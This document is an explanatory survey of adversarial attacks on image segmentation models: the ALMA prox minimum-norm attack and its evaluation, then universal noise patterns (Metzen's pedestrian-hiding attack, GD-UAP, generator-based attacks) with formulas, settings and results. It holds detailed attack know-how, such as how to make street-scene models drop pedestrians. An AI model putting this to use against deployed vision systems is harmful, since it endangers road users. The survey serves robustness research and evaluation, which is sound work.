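$$P(u,\rho,\mu)=\begin{cases}\mu u+\mu\rho u^2+\tfrac16\rho^2u^3 & u\ge 0,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu u}{1-\max(1,\rho)\,u} & u<0.\end{cases}$$

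In ALMA, the new multiplier at each iteration is the slope of $P$ at the current value of the constraint. With ALMA prox's starting values of $\mu=1$, $\rho=0.01$ and $w=1$, the slope is 1.01 for a correctly labelled pixel at $d=0.5$ and 0.44 for a mislabelled one at $d=-0.5$. So at first, mislabelled pixels lose weight quickly and correct ones hardly gain any. If the attack makes no progress for a set number of iterations, it increases $\rho$, by a factor of two in ALMA prox. When $\rho$ reaches 1, the slope for the correct pixel is 2.1.

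Updating the multipliers at every iteration makes them spike, so ALMA averages each new value with the old ones. On one image of a handwritten digit, Rony, Granger and colleagues found that this averaging reduced the Euclidean length of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71.

Unlike the weights in SegPGD, a pixel's multiplier depends on its results in earlier iterations. A pixel that has stayed correctly labelled for a hundred iterations gets more weight than one that has only just returned to its correct label.

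The same memory causes trouble with pixels that never flip. Their multipliers would keep growing and push the whole change to a larger size for very little gain. Since 99% of the pixels is enough, ALMA prox gradually drops the hardest ones. At iteration $t$ of $N$ it keeps the pixels whose $d_i$ is at or below the percentile

$$1-(1-0.99)\frac{t-1}{N-1},$$

which falls from 100% to 99% over the run. In a test on one Cityscapes model this made the changes only slightly smaller, and dropping the hardest 1% from the start worked equally well.

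The factor $w$ balances the constraints against the norm. While fewer than 99% of the pixels are wrong, the attack divides $w$ by 0.98 at each iteration. Once it reaches 99%, it divides by 1.02 instead, so the constraints lose weight and the change can shrink until some pixels become correct again. ($w$ always stays between 0.1 and 1.)

### Why the norm needs its own step

The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest entry of the change, so a gradient step on the norm would reduce only that entry, after which another would be the largest. A change to a full Cityscapes image has 6.3 million entries, one for each colour value.

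ALMA prox therefore uses the gradient only for the constraints and handles the norm with a proximal step. If $v$ is the change after the gradient step and $\lambda$ is the step size, the proximal step replaces $v$ by

$$\arg\min_p\ \tfrac12\|p-v\|_2^2+\lambda\|p\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+p\in[0,1]^D.$$

The first term keeps the new change close to $v$, and the second makes its largest entry smaller. The solution clips every entry of $v$ to between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and to the range of valid colour values. Only $\beta$ is unknown, and the objective is convex in $\beta$, so a ternary search can find the minimum. Each round compares the objective at two points in the interval and discards the third of the interval that cannot contain the minimum. At most 29 rounds give $\beta$ to within $10^{-5}$.

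For example, take $v=(0.9,\,0.5,\,0.2)$ and $\lambda=0.6$, ignoring the range of valid colours. The best limit is $\beta=0.4$, which lowers the two larger entries to 0.4 and leaves the smallest unchanged, giving $(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. The reductions of 0.5 and 0.1 add up to $\lambda$.

PGD also clips its changes, but the evaluator fixes the limit in advance, whereas ALMA prox sets a new limit at every iteration. The full method also adapts the step for each colour value to the size of its recent gradients, as the Adam optimiser does in training.

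### Changes smaller than one colour level

Rony and colleagues tested the attack on the validation images of Pascal VOC 2012 and Cityscapes. They attacked convolutional models (two versions of DeepLabV3+ and an HRNet), two SegFormer transformers, and DeepLabV3 models trained with DDC-AT, a method meant to make them robust. DAG was the main baseline. The other baselines came from image classification. FMN and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks, while PGD needed a 13-round binary search to find the smallest budget at which it succeeded. Houdini had no public implementation and is missing from the comparison.

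The table gives the median and mean size of the untargeted changes, in levels out of 255:

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, Pascal VOC | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | DDC-AT, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 / 120.93 | 255 / 236.77 | – |
| PGD, logit ratio | 7.22 / 26.42 | 17.75 / 24.23 | – |
| DAG, larger step | 5.69 / 6.63 | 6.30 / 7.51 | 16.99 / 25.81 |
| FMN | 0.46 / 38.34 | 1.97 / 96.57 | 37.54 / 128.67 |
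| PDPGD | 0.73 / 1.77 | 1.06 / 2.82 | 43.61 / 58.10 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 1.01 |

Across the seven ordinarily trained models, the median change for ALMA prox is between 0.24 and 0.51 levels, and DAG's is 17 to 27 times as large. On the Cityscapes DeepLabV3+ model, ALMA prox succeeded on every image with a change of less than 0.55 levels, and the model's mIoU at that size was 2.1%. An earlier evaluation with weaker attacks reported mIoUs of about 50% at one full level. As in the worked example, FMN's mean on this model (96.57 levels) is far above its median (1.97) because the attack failed on about 35% of the images.

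PGD with cross-entropy failed on most Cityscapes images in the untargeted test, but in a targeted test on the same model its median perturbation was 3.49 levels. The untargeted cross-entropy gradient stays large on pixels that are already misclassified, which probably explains much of the difference. In a targeted attack, a pixel's gradient shrinks as it reaches the target class, so the remaining pixels dominate.

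As with DAG, saving the attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files would undo many of these changes, as Rony and colleagues acknowledge. Because they attacked Cityscapes images at their original size and the median change was 0.24 levels, rounding would restore more than half of the images exactly. The attacker would have to feed unrounded pixel values directly into the model or accept changes of at least one level. The tiny norms still show how little change it takes to make an ordinary model fail completely.

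ALMA prox runs the model forwards and backwards 500 times per image. On an A100 graphics processor, this took 28 seconds per image for the Pascal VOC DeepLabV3+ model and 162 seconds for the Cityscapes one. DAG with the larger step, which stops as soon as it succeeds, took 2 seconds for the Pascal VOC model and 20 seconds for the Cityscapes one. PGD with its binary search took about as long as ALMA prox, so the proximal step adds little time.

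### The search fails on a robust model

The DDC-AT models were not robust, so this benchmark could not show how ALMA prox performs against a robust one. Croce and colleagues tested it on a robust model, using 160 random Pascal VOC images and two versions of the same network, one trained normally and the other adversarially. They measured the share of images on which an attack cannot mislabel 99% of the pixels within a given budget, which is ALMA prox's own criterion.

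ALMA prox, the masked cross-entropy attack and the ensemble SEA performed about equally on the ordinary model, with SEA slightly ahead at most budgets. Their results differed widely on the robust model. At a budget of 32/255, the masked cross-entropy attack left 0% of the images robust after 300 iterations, while ALMA prox left 77% after 500.

Croce and colleagues call the two threat models "not comparable", but both attacks are scored on the same question. The bounded attack found a successful change within 32/255 for all 160 images, so every true minimal norm is at most 32/255. ALMA prox failed to find such a change for about 123 of them. Those failures come from its search and don't count against the minimum-norm question itself.

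An evaluator can also find the smallest sufficient change with a bounded attack, by running it at different budgets and keeping the smallest one that works. With 300 iterations per budget, a 13-round binary search takes 3,900 iterations per image, almost eight times as many as ALMA prox. The bounded attack needs less computation for a single point on the robustness curve, but a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, provided that its search can be trusted.

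The default settings may explain part of the failure. ALMA prox's step size starts at 0.001, about a quarter of a level, and falls to a tenth of that. On an ordinary Cityscapes model, the initial step is about as large as the median final change. Moving a colour value by 32 levels would take about 125 steps of the initial size in the same direction, but the steps shrink and the proximal step keeps pulling the value back. Croce and colleagues ran ALMA prox with its defaults, so we can't infer from their result how it would do with larger steps or more iterations.

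Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) later found the same split between ordinary and robust models in an independent test, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. They ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained models and several ordinary ones, and clipped every change to 8/255. On Cityscapes, ALMA prox left 0.8% pixel accuracy on an ordinary DeepLabV3 and 0.9% on the DDC-AT version. A third DeepLabV3, trained only on attacked images, scored 84.7% on clean images and 82.4% under ALMA prox, but 48.4% when the worst of the ten attacks was taken for each image.

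This test is harder on ALMA prox than the one by Croce and colleagues. If the attack succeeds with a change of 20 levels and the evaluator shrinks it to 8, the result may not be the most harmful change of that size. The 82.4% reflects both a weak search and a mismatch between the attack's goal and what the test measures. A large norm from ALMA prox is poor evidence that a model is robust, though a small one proves that it is not.

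### What the 99% criterion leaves out

The 99% threshold predates ALMA prox. The published description of DAG requires every attacked pixel to be misclassified, but its released code stops at 99%, because on a dataset like Cityscapes an attack rarely reaches 100% even after hundreds of iterations. Rony and colleagues concede that any threshold is arbitrary. They chose a share of pixels over mIoU because mIoU gives small regions more influence and doesn't show how many of the constraints the attack has met.

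In a street scene, a small region can be the part that matters. One per cent of a full Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, and a pedestrian 80 pixels wide and 250 tall covers 20,000. The criterion counts an attack as a success even if it mislabels everything except this pedestrian. If an attack relabels only the pedestrian as road, it changes the labels of less than 1% of the pixels, so the criterion counts the image as robust.

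Suppose that in the fifth image of the worked example, an attacker needs 6 levels to mislabel 99% of the pixels but only 0.5 to make a cyclist disappear. The robustness curve counts that image as robust at every budget below 6, even if an attack at 5 levels mislabels 98% of the pixels. The 77% of images that ALMA prox left robust may therefore include some with a good deal of damage.

Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are easier to remove from the predictions of some robust models. In their examples, the attacks removed small birds completely but only part of a large bird. They also computed mIoU in two ways for one of the robust Pascal VOC models of Croce and colleagues. Under attack at 8/255, mIoU was 32.8% when they pooled the pixels of all images, which lets large objects dominate each class, but 13.2% when they scored each image separately and averaged the results. On clean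 images the two figures were close, at 72.1% and 74.1%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that such models are robust on large objects at the expense of small ones.

A minimum-norm attack could measure this directly. If the mask $m$ is 1 on the cyclist's pixels and 0 elsewhere, ALMA prox searches for the smallest change that mislabels 99% of those pixels, regardless of what happens to the other labels. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would also need the other labels to stay the same. Rony and colleagues considered erasing a class in this way for their targeted attacks on Cityscapes, but it wasn't clear which class to erase. Instead, they used the same target map for every image, a smoothed version of the most common label at each position.

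Erasing a small object would also require a different success criterion. If the cyclist covers less than 1% of the image, the model's correct labels for the unaltered photograph already match more than 99% of the target map, so the smallest sufficient change is zero. The evaluator would have to set one threshold for the cyclist and another for the rest of the scene.

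## How can one noise pattern control the output for every image?

An attacker who fits the noise to each image has to see the image first and then run the model on it tens or hundreds of times, which takes too long for someone tampering with a live camera. With a universal perturbation, the attacker does all the computing beforehand and then only has to add the same noise to each new image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues discovered such patterns for image classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then clips the pattern so that no pixel value changes by more than 10 levels out of 255. Patterns built on 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on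 the network. They attribute this to the geometry of the classifier, because the smallest changes that move an image out of its current class have similar directions for many images. In one network, a random change with a Euclidean length of 2,000 altered 10% of the labels. A random change of the same length, drawn from the 100 dimensions that best captured those smallest changes, altered 38%, and the optimised pattern altered about 85%.

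### Half a million labels per image

It wasn't obvious that segmentation models would have the same weakness. A classifier gives each image one label, and Moosavi-Dezfooli's patterns only had to change it to any other label. Metzen and colleagues wanted to choose the label of every pixel. Each pixel's label depends on an area of the image called its receptive field. The receptive fields of different pixels largely overlap, so the noise needed to produce the chosen label at one pixel can conflict with the noise needed at another. An image-specific attack can resolve these conflicts differently for each image, but a universal pattern has to resolve them with the same noise for all images.

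A single noise pattern has far fewer free values than the number of labels it must control. Metzen and colleagues used Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, and a pattern of that size has about 1.57 million free values, three for each pixel. Their 2,975 training images together have 1.56 billion pixels, each with a label, so there are about a thousand labels for each free value. Neighbouring pixels usually share a label, which makes the problem easier than it would be if the labels were independent.

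### A fixed map, or the same scene without pedestrians

Metzen and colleagues set two goals. The first, a static target, is to make the model return the same segmentation whatever the image shows. They had in mind a fixed surveillance camera, where an attacker could save the model's output for an empty shop and make the model return it during a burglary.

A moving car would give such an attack away, because the output would stay the same while the scene changed. The dynamic target therefore keeps the model's own segmentation of each image, except that one class disappears. Let $\hat y_a$ be the predicted class of pixel $a$ in the unaltered image, and $I_o$ the set of pixels predicted as pedestrian. Then

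$$y^{\text{target}}_a=\begin{cases}\hat y_a & a\notin I_o,\\ \hat y_{b} & a\in I_o,\ \text{where } b \text{ is the pixel outside } I_o \text{ nearest to } a.\end{cases}$$

A pedestrian's feet typically become road or pavement, and the head may become part of the building behind. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) had already used this rule to attack single images. With a budget of about 10 levels, its attacks hid over 85% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved over 97% of the rest.

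Both targets can come from the model's predictions instead of the true labels, so the attacker needs no hand-labelled images. The attacker needs targets only for the training images, so there are none to compute during the attack, when the model's owner runs the model as usual.

### Weighing pedestrians against the background

Pedestrians usually cover a small part of a street scene. If every pixel counts equally, the attack can reach a low loss by leaving the background alone and ignoring the pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues therefore weight the two groups:

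$$J^{\omega}=\frac{1}{|I|}\Big\{\omega\sum_{a\in I_o}\mathcal L_a+(1-\omega)\sum_{a\notin I_o}\mathcal L_a\Big\}.$$

$I$ is the set of all pixels and $\mathcal L_a$ is the cross-entropy between the model's output at pixel $a$ and the target label, which the attacker minimises. At $\omega=0.5$ all pixels count equally. If pedestrians cover 1% of the image, $\omega=0.99$ gives pedestrian and background pixels the same total weight. Metzen and colleagues mostly used 0.9999, which makes one pedestrian pixel count as much as 9,999 background pixels.

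Their attack ignores pixels that already have the target label with a confidence above 0.75, which also helps with the dynamic target. A background pixel's target is the label it already has, so most of the confident background pixels contribute nothing when the attack starts. They begin to contribute only when the pattern lowers their confidence to 0.75.

### Averaging over images

The pattern $\Xi$ starts at zero. At each iteration the attacker adds it to all $m$ training images, averages the gradients and moves every value of the pattern by one step:

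$$\Xi^{(n+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\Big\{\Xi^{(n)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\nabla_x J^{\omega}\big(f(x^{(k)}+\Xi^{(n)}),\,y^{\text{target},k}\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

This is the targeted version of PGD, but it uses the gradient averaged over images instead of a single image's gradient. The step size $\alpha$ is one level, and the attack runs for 60 iterations. Using all 2,975 training images therefore requires 178,500 gradient computations for one pattern.

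Because the attack averages the gradients before taking the sign, one image with a strong gradient can outweigh several others. Suppose three images give gradients of −5, 1 and 1 for the same colour value. The average is −1, so the value rises by one level, although two of the three images would have lowered it. Moosavi-Dezfooli's algorithm instead adjusts the noise for one image at a time. Each adjustment may undo an earlier one, so the algorithm needs several passes.

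### Repeating a tile

A pattern with over a million free values can overfit. It may work on the training pedestrians, at the positions where they stand, but fail on others. To prevent this, Metzen and colleagues optimise a smaller tile of $h$ by $w$ pixels and repeat it across the image, so that $\Xi_{i,j}=\Xi_{i+h,j}=\Xi_{i,j+w}$.

For a colour image 8 pixels wide and 4 tall, a full-size pattern has $8\times4\times3=96$ free values. A 4-by-4 tile has 48 and appears twice, side by side, while a 2-by-2 tile has 12 and appears eight times. If one value in the 4-by-4 tile has a gradient of −3 in the left copy and 1 in the right copy, the average is −1. The attack therefore raises the value in both copies, although following the right copy's gradient alone would lower it.

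For a tile that fits $R$ times in one direction and $S$ times in the other, the attacker averages over all copies and all images:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{RSm}\sum_{k,r,s} g^{(k)}_{r,s},$$

where $g^{(k)}_{r,s}$ is the gradient that training image $k$ gives for the copy of the tile in row $r$ and column $s$. The attacker then updates the tile with the sign of $\bar g$, as before. The counts for the reduced Cityscapes images are:

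| Pattern | Free values | Copies per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, 1024 × 512 | 1,572,864 | 1 |
| 512 × 512 tile | 786,432 | 2 |
| 256 × 256 tile | 196,608 | 8 |
| 128 × 128 tile | 49,152 | 32 |

A smaller tile has fewer values to fit, and each value averages gradients from more places in each image. With 1,700 training images, that is 3,400 gradients per value for the 512-pixel tile and 54,400 for the 128-pixel tile.

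A tiled pattern applies the same noise in several places, which suits pedestrians because they can stand almost anywhere. Tiling works poorly for a static target, a fixed map that may need a building on the left and sky on the right, and Metzen and colleagues did not use it there. For pedestrians they settled on the 512-pixel tile, which spans the full height of the image and appears twice, side by side. The noise can still differ between the top of the image and the road at the bottom.

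### One street for every street

The attacked model was FCN-8s, a fully convolutional network built on VGG-16. Its first part reduces the image to a coarse map of class scores, and its second part enlarges that map, adding finer detail from earlier layers. The model reached 64.8% mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images, which come from different towns than the training images.

For the static attack, Metzen and colleagues picked the label map of one arbitrary street as the target and trained a pattern on all 2,975 training images. Success is the share of pixels that receive the target's label:

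| Largest change (levels) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (%) | 60.9 | 82.0 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| New images (%) | 60.9 | 80.3 | 91.0 | 96.3 |

At a noise strength of 10 levels, which Metzen and colleagues say a person notices only on closer inspection, the model returned almost the same wrong street for scenes it had never processed. The success rate hardly drops on new images, even without tiling. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large training set and the consistent target. Every training image pushes a given pixel towards the same label, so there is little about individual images to memorise.

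The lower success rates are less impressive than they look because street scenes resemble each other. They have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so the prediction for an unaltered image already matches part of the target. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) ran the static attack on two other networks, DeepLabv3+ and HRNet, and only about half of the Cityscapes pixels ended up with a wrong label. They suggest that the target and the true scene coincide in areas such as the street and the sky. If half of the pixels match Metzen's target before the attack, the 60.9% success rate at 2 levels is a net gain of only 22% of the remaining pixels, which looks weak. The 91.0% rate at 10 levels is a gain of 82%, which is still strong.

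### The pattern looks like its target

A static pattern contains visible traces of its target scene. Where the target has buildings or fences, for example, the noise consists mostly of horizontal and vertical edges. When Metzen and colleagues gave the model the noise without a photograph, its prediction strongly resembled the target map, so the model responds to the noise itself as a faint picture of the target.

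Metzen and colleagues suggest that a useful property of models, tolerance to changes in contrast, lets a faint picture override a photograph that a person still sees clearly. A good model recognises a building in fog or dusk as well as in bright sun, so it has to respond to low-contrast edges. Such edges in the noise may then affect the output more than the high-contrast edges in the scene. Metzen and colleagues did not test this possibility, for instance by comparing models that tolerate changes in contrast to different degrees.

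Later work on classifiers supports part of this account. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) compares a network's output for an attacked image with its outputs for the clean image and for the perturbation alone. With targeted universal perturbations, the output for the attacked image is almost uncorrelated with the output for the clean one. The paper concludes that the perturbation acts as the feature and the image as noise. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) attributes most of the success of universal patterns to their semantic content (structure that the network associates with a class). Neither result shows how the network combines the image and the perturbation, but both fit what Metzen and colleagues saw when they ran the model on the noise alone.

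The same account doesn't easily explain the dynamic target, where the attacker wants to hide pedestrians but keep the background labels. A pattern that drowned out the photograph would destroy those labels too, so the noise has to suppress the pedestrian class while leaving the network able to recognize the rest of the photograph.

### Hiding the pedestrians

Metzen and colleagues trained the dynamic pattern on the 1,700 or so training images that contain pedestrians, and scored its two goals separately. The first score is the share of pixels originally predicted as pedestrian that now have any other label. The second is the share of the remaining pixels that keep their original predicted label. With the 512-pixel tile and $\omega=0.9999$, they found:

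| Largest change (levels) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden, training (%) | 40 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Pedestrian pixels hidden, new images (%) | 34 | 81 | 92 | 93 |
| Background preserved, training (%) | 95 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Background preserved, new images (%) | 94 | 85 | 86 | 87 |

With a budget of 2 levels, the pattern is too weak to hide most pedestrians even in the training images. At 10 levels it hides all of them there and 92% in new images, so the remaining failures are due to overfitting. Doubling the budget to 20 barely reduces those failures. The static pattern showed a much smaller gap between training and new images. The pedestrian-hiding pattern probably overfits more because only a few of the 1,700 images have a pedestrian at any given spot, which leaves few examples for training the noise there.

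Experiments with 100 to 1,700 training images and several tile sizes fit this explanation. On the training images, the attack hid nearly 100% of pedestrian pixels with every combination. On new images, it hid more of them with more training data or smaller tiles, but it usually preserved less of the background as the hiding improved. The background was damaged on the training images too, so overfitting can't be the cause. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the pattern had too little freedom or that the optimisation was too weak. In the same comparison, image-specific noise hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly, which shows that an attack can do both. Using one pattern for all images mostly sacrifices the background.

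The weight $\omega$ sets the exchange rate between the two goals. On new images at 10 levels:

| $\omega$ | Equal weights | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden (%) | 41 | 70 | 83 | 88 | 92 |
| Background preserved (%) | 96 | 94 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

If pedestrians cover 1% of the image, a 14% loss of the background means that the attack at $\omega=0.9999$ changes about 73,000 background pixels while hiding about 4,800 pedestrian pixels, or about 15 unwanted changes for every pixel hidden.

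Metzen and colleagues aimed for an attack that a person monitoring the output would not notice. They concede that closer inspection would probably raise suspicion, because the altered segmentation looks uneven. A simple program can also detect the attack. Maag and Fischer measured how uncertain the model was about each pixel, averaged this over the image and trained a logistic regression to tell clean images from attacked ones. They trained it on a different attack, and it still sorted up to 96.89% of images correctly when the attack removed pedestrians from the output of DeepLabv3+. This figure is optimistic because Maag and Fischer allowed the noise 25.5 levels, far more than Metzen's usual 10, and reported the best of 40 detection thresholds. They also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could add the model's uncertainty to the loss.

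The hiding score also has limitations. It counts pixels, so 92% could mean that almost every pedestrian shrinks to a sliver or that one in twelve stays fully visible, a difference that matters for emergency braking. Any new label counts as hiding, even when a pedestrian becomes a "rider", the Cityscapes class for people on bicycles and motorcycles, though a car should brake for both. And because the score starts from the model's own predictions, it excludes pedestrians the model missed without the attack. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) says more generally that the success rate is well defined for classifiers but unclear for segmentation.

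### One network, digital images and the whole frame

Metzen and colleagues built all their patterns for one architecture, FCN-8s, which was already well behind the best models of 2017. A pattern made for FCN-8s badly damaged the output of a second network, PSPNet, but did not make it produce the target map. An attacker who wants to control the output therefore has to optimise the pattern on the attacked model or a very similar one.

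The method also works on newer networks. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) tested both universal attacks on three convolutional networks and two transformers. With the static pattern, DeepLabv3+ reproduced large areas of the target accurately and with little uncertainty. The transformers were often more robust across all the attacks in the study, including image-specific ones. Other researchers have since built universal patterns for promptable models, which segment whatever the user asks for, so the noise has to work for any prompt as well as any image. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) attacks SAM2, and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) attacks its successor.

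Switching to new scenes weakens the patterns less than switching to a new network. Metzen and colleagues added their Cityscapes patterns to images from CamVid, another set of street scenes, without further tuning. The static pattern gave 78% of the pixels their target label, compared with 91% on Cityscapes. The dynamic pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background.

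All these experiments add the noise to digital images, where the attacker controls every pixel exactly. A universal pattern removes one obstacle to a physical attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know the next frame. But the noise still has to cover the whole frame, including the sky, where nobody can print a pattern. The noise also has to stay fixed relative to the image, so painting it on a road or wall wouldn't work, because its position in the frame would change as the car moves.

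The camera itself is a more promising place for the pattern. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2019) cites work by Li and colleagues in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera in effect adds the same perturbation to every image. A sticker on the lens would move with the camera and cover the whole view. But it would be badly out of focus, and the patterns of Metzen and colleagues consist largely of fine edges, so an attacker would have to optimise a much smoother pattern. The success rates above don't show how well such a pattern would work.

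## What does an attacker need in order to build a universal pattern?

Metzen and colleagues needed no hand-made labels, but they had full access to the attacked model and used thousands of images of street scenes. Using more images takes more computing time. If the model belongs to someone else, it also takes more queries, which may cost money and expose the attacker.

Many attackers have less information. A company may publish a model's parameters but keep its training images private. The user of a promptable model may decide what to segment only after the attacker has altered the image. Some later universal attacks work under these restrictions, while others use more information, such as the true labels, to do more damage.

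### No images from the training set

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, removed the images from the optimisation. Their method, GD-UAP, needs the parameters of the attacked model but neither its training images nor any labels. Without images, the attacker can't measure whether a label has changed, so GD-UAP disturbs the features that the network computes on the way to its labels. It feeds the noise pattern $\delta$ into the network on its own and solves

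$$\min_\delta\ -\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|l_i(\delta)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 10\text{ levels},$$

where $l_i(\delta)$ is the output of the $i$-th of $K$ convolutional layers. The idea is that noise which produces strong responses by itself will also interfere with the network's response to a photograph, and that each layer will pass the disturbance on to the next. Mopuri and colleagues confirmed this build-up on VGG-16, an image classifier, where the relative change in the features grew from layer to layer.

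The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so only the relative growth of each layer's response matters. Raising one layer's norm from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.69, and so does raising another's from 100 to 200. In a plain sum, the second change would count a hundred times as much, and the layers with the largest outputs would dominate. This may be why the product gave stronger patterns than a sum in the reported tests.

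The values of the pattern soon reach the limit of 10 levels, and clipping then cancels any further step in the same direction. When the share of values at the limit stops growing, GD-UAP halves every value, which preserves the pattern's shape and leaves room for new steps. The attacker decides when to stop by testing the pattern on 1,000 unrelated pictures. For the segmentation models, these came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Data-free" therefore means only that the attacker has no images from the model's training set.

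During this optimisation the network receives values between −10 and 10, but in use it receives photographs with values from 0 to 255. Mopuri and colleagues reduce the mismatch by adding the pattern to random noise with the same mean as the training images and roughly the same range. An attacker with real images can add the pattern to those instead, and the objective still uses no labels.

They attacked two FCNs and two versions of DeepLab, a later segmentation design, on Pascal VOC. The table gives the mIoU (%) that remained:

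| Model | Clean | Random noise as the attack | No data | Image range only | All training images | Images with less background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 46.2 | 45.7 | 15.4 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| FCN-8s | 65.5 | 64.3 | 42.8 | 39.1 | 33.6 | 28.1 |
| DeepLab, VGG-16 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 44.9 | 27.4 |
| DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 37.5 | 39.0 |

GD-UAP without data lowers the models' scores by 19 to 31 points, while random noise of the same size lowers them by at most about 1.5. Using the range of the images increases GD-UAP's effect by only two points on average, and it slightly weakens the attack on the ResNet-101 model. On image classifiers, the same information raised the share of changed labels by about ten points.

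Mopuri and colleagues write that the attack improves steadily as the attacker learns more about the data, but in their results this holds only for FCN-8s. Against the VGG-16 DeepLab, a pattern built on all 10,582 training images did less damage than one built without any. They attribute this to the background class, which fills 65.4% of the training pixels, so the pattern mostly disturbs background features. They then selected 2,833 images in which background covers less than half of the picture. Patterns built on this subset beat the no-data patterns on all four models, by 7 to 17 points. To select such images, an attacker would need either labels or the model's own predictions.

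The GD-UAP paper also compares its attack with DAG, an image-specific attack by Xie and colleagues. On the two DeepLab models, GD-UAP without data leaves a lower mIoU than DAG does (36.9% against 44.0%, and 56.4% against 73.0%). The comparison is uneven, because GD-UAP's noise was built with access to the attacked models, whereas DAG's was much smaller and came from a different model. On the two FCNs, where both attacks were built with access to the attacked model, DAG did more damage, but its noise was fitted to each image.

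A method based on changing labels depends much more on having images like the model's training data. On the classifier GoogLeNet, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed 78.5% of labels when it used photographs from ImageNet, the dataset the model was trained on, 28.2% with photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes, and 10.6% with random noise. GD-UAP changed 71.4% with random noise. Mopuri and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for segmentation. A newer method, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), draws substitute images from the universal pattern, but its results are for ImageNet classifiers.

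### A network that draws the noise

An attacker who has images can also train a second network to produce the pattern. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, feed a fixed random image $Z$ into a generator $f_\Theta$ and scale its output to the permitted size:

$$\Xi=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|f_\Theta(Z)\|_\infty}\Big)\,f_\Theta(Z).$$

The attacker adds the pattern $\Xi$ to the training images, runs the attacked model and uses the gradient to update the generator's weights $\Theta$. After training, the attacker keeps the pattern and no longer needs the generator. Metzen's method instead adjusts the pattern's values directly.

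Poursaeed and colleagues chose their set-up to match Metzen's static attack, with the same architecture (FCN-8s), target map, image size and noise limits. The table shows the share of pixels in new Cityscapes images that received the target's label:

| Largest change (levels) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, one pattern for all images (%) | 79.5 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Metzen and colleagues (%) | 80.3 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
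| Generator, new noise for each image (%) | 87.0 | 96.3 | 98.2 |

The two universal attacks perform almost equally in this nearly like-for-like comparison. The second row repeats Metzen's published figures, so the two FCN-8s models may have had different weights, which could easily explain a difference of one point. The generator's main advantage is that it can also take the photograph as input and fit the noise to it in a single pass, which takes 0.13 to 0.34 seconds per image, depending on the generator.

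Poursaeed and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks. A universal pattern reduced mIoU to 12.8% at 5 levels, 4.0% at 10 and 2.1% at 20, while noise fitted to each image reduced it to 6.9%, 2.1% and 0.4%. Their method can use the true labels, or it can push the model towards the class it predicts as least likely, which needs no labels and worked about as well in their experiments.

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, use a generator to edit the predicted scene. Their noise depends on the photograph, so it is not universal, but one trained generator serves every image. The attacker must therefore see each frame and run the generator on it. The noise limit is again 10 levels, and they train the generator with full access to the attacked model. It can make three kinds of edit:

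- To remove people, the attack gives each of their pixels the class that the model originally ranked second.
- To add people, it copies the outline of a person from another source into the target map.
- To move people, it removes them in one place and adds them in another.

With a small generator on Cityscapes, removal changed 74.7% of the chosen pixels as intended and preserved the labels of 91.4% of the others. Adding changed 91.3% and preserved 92.8%, and moving changed 67.7% and preserved 88.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding is easier because the generator can ignore what surrounds the new person. Their published loss weights every pixel equally, so weighting the chosen pixels more heavily, as Metzen's attack does, might improve removal.

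During training, a second output of the generator must segment the original photograph correctly. Chen and colleagues reason that a network must locate objects to alter their labels. Without this extra task, removal on Cityscapes fell from 74.7% to 62.9%.

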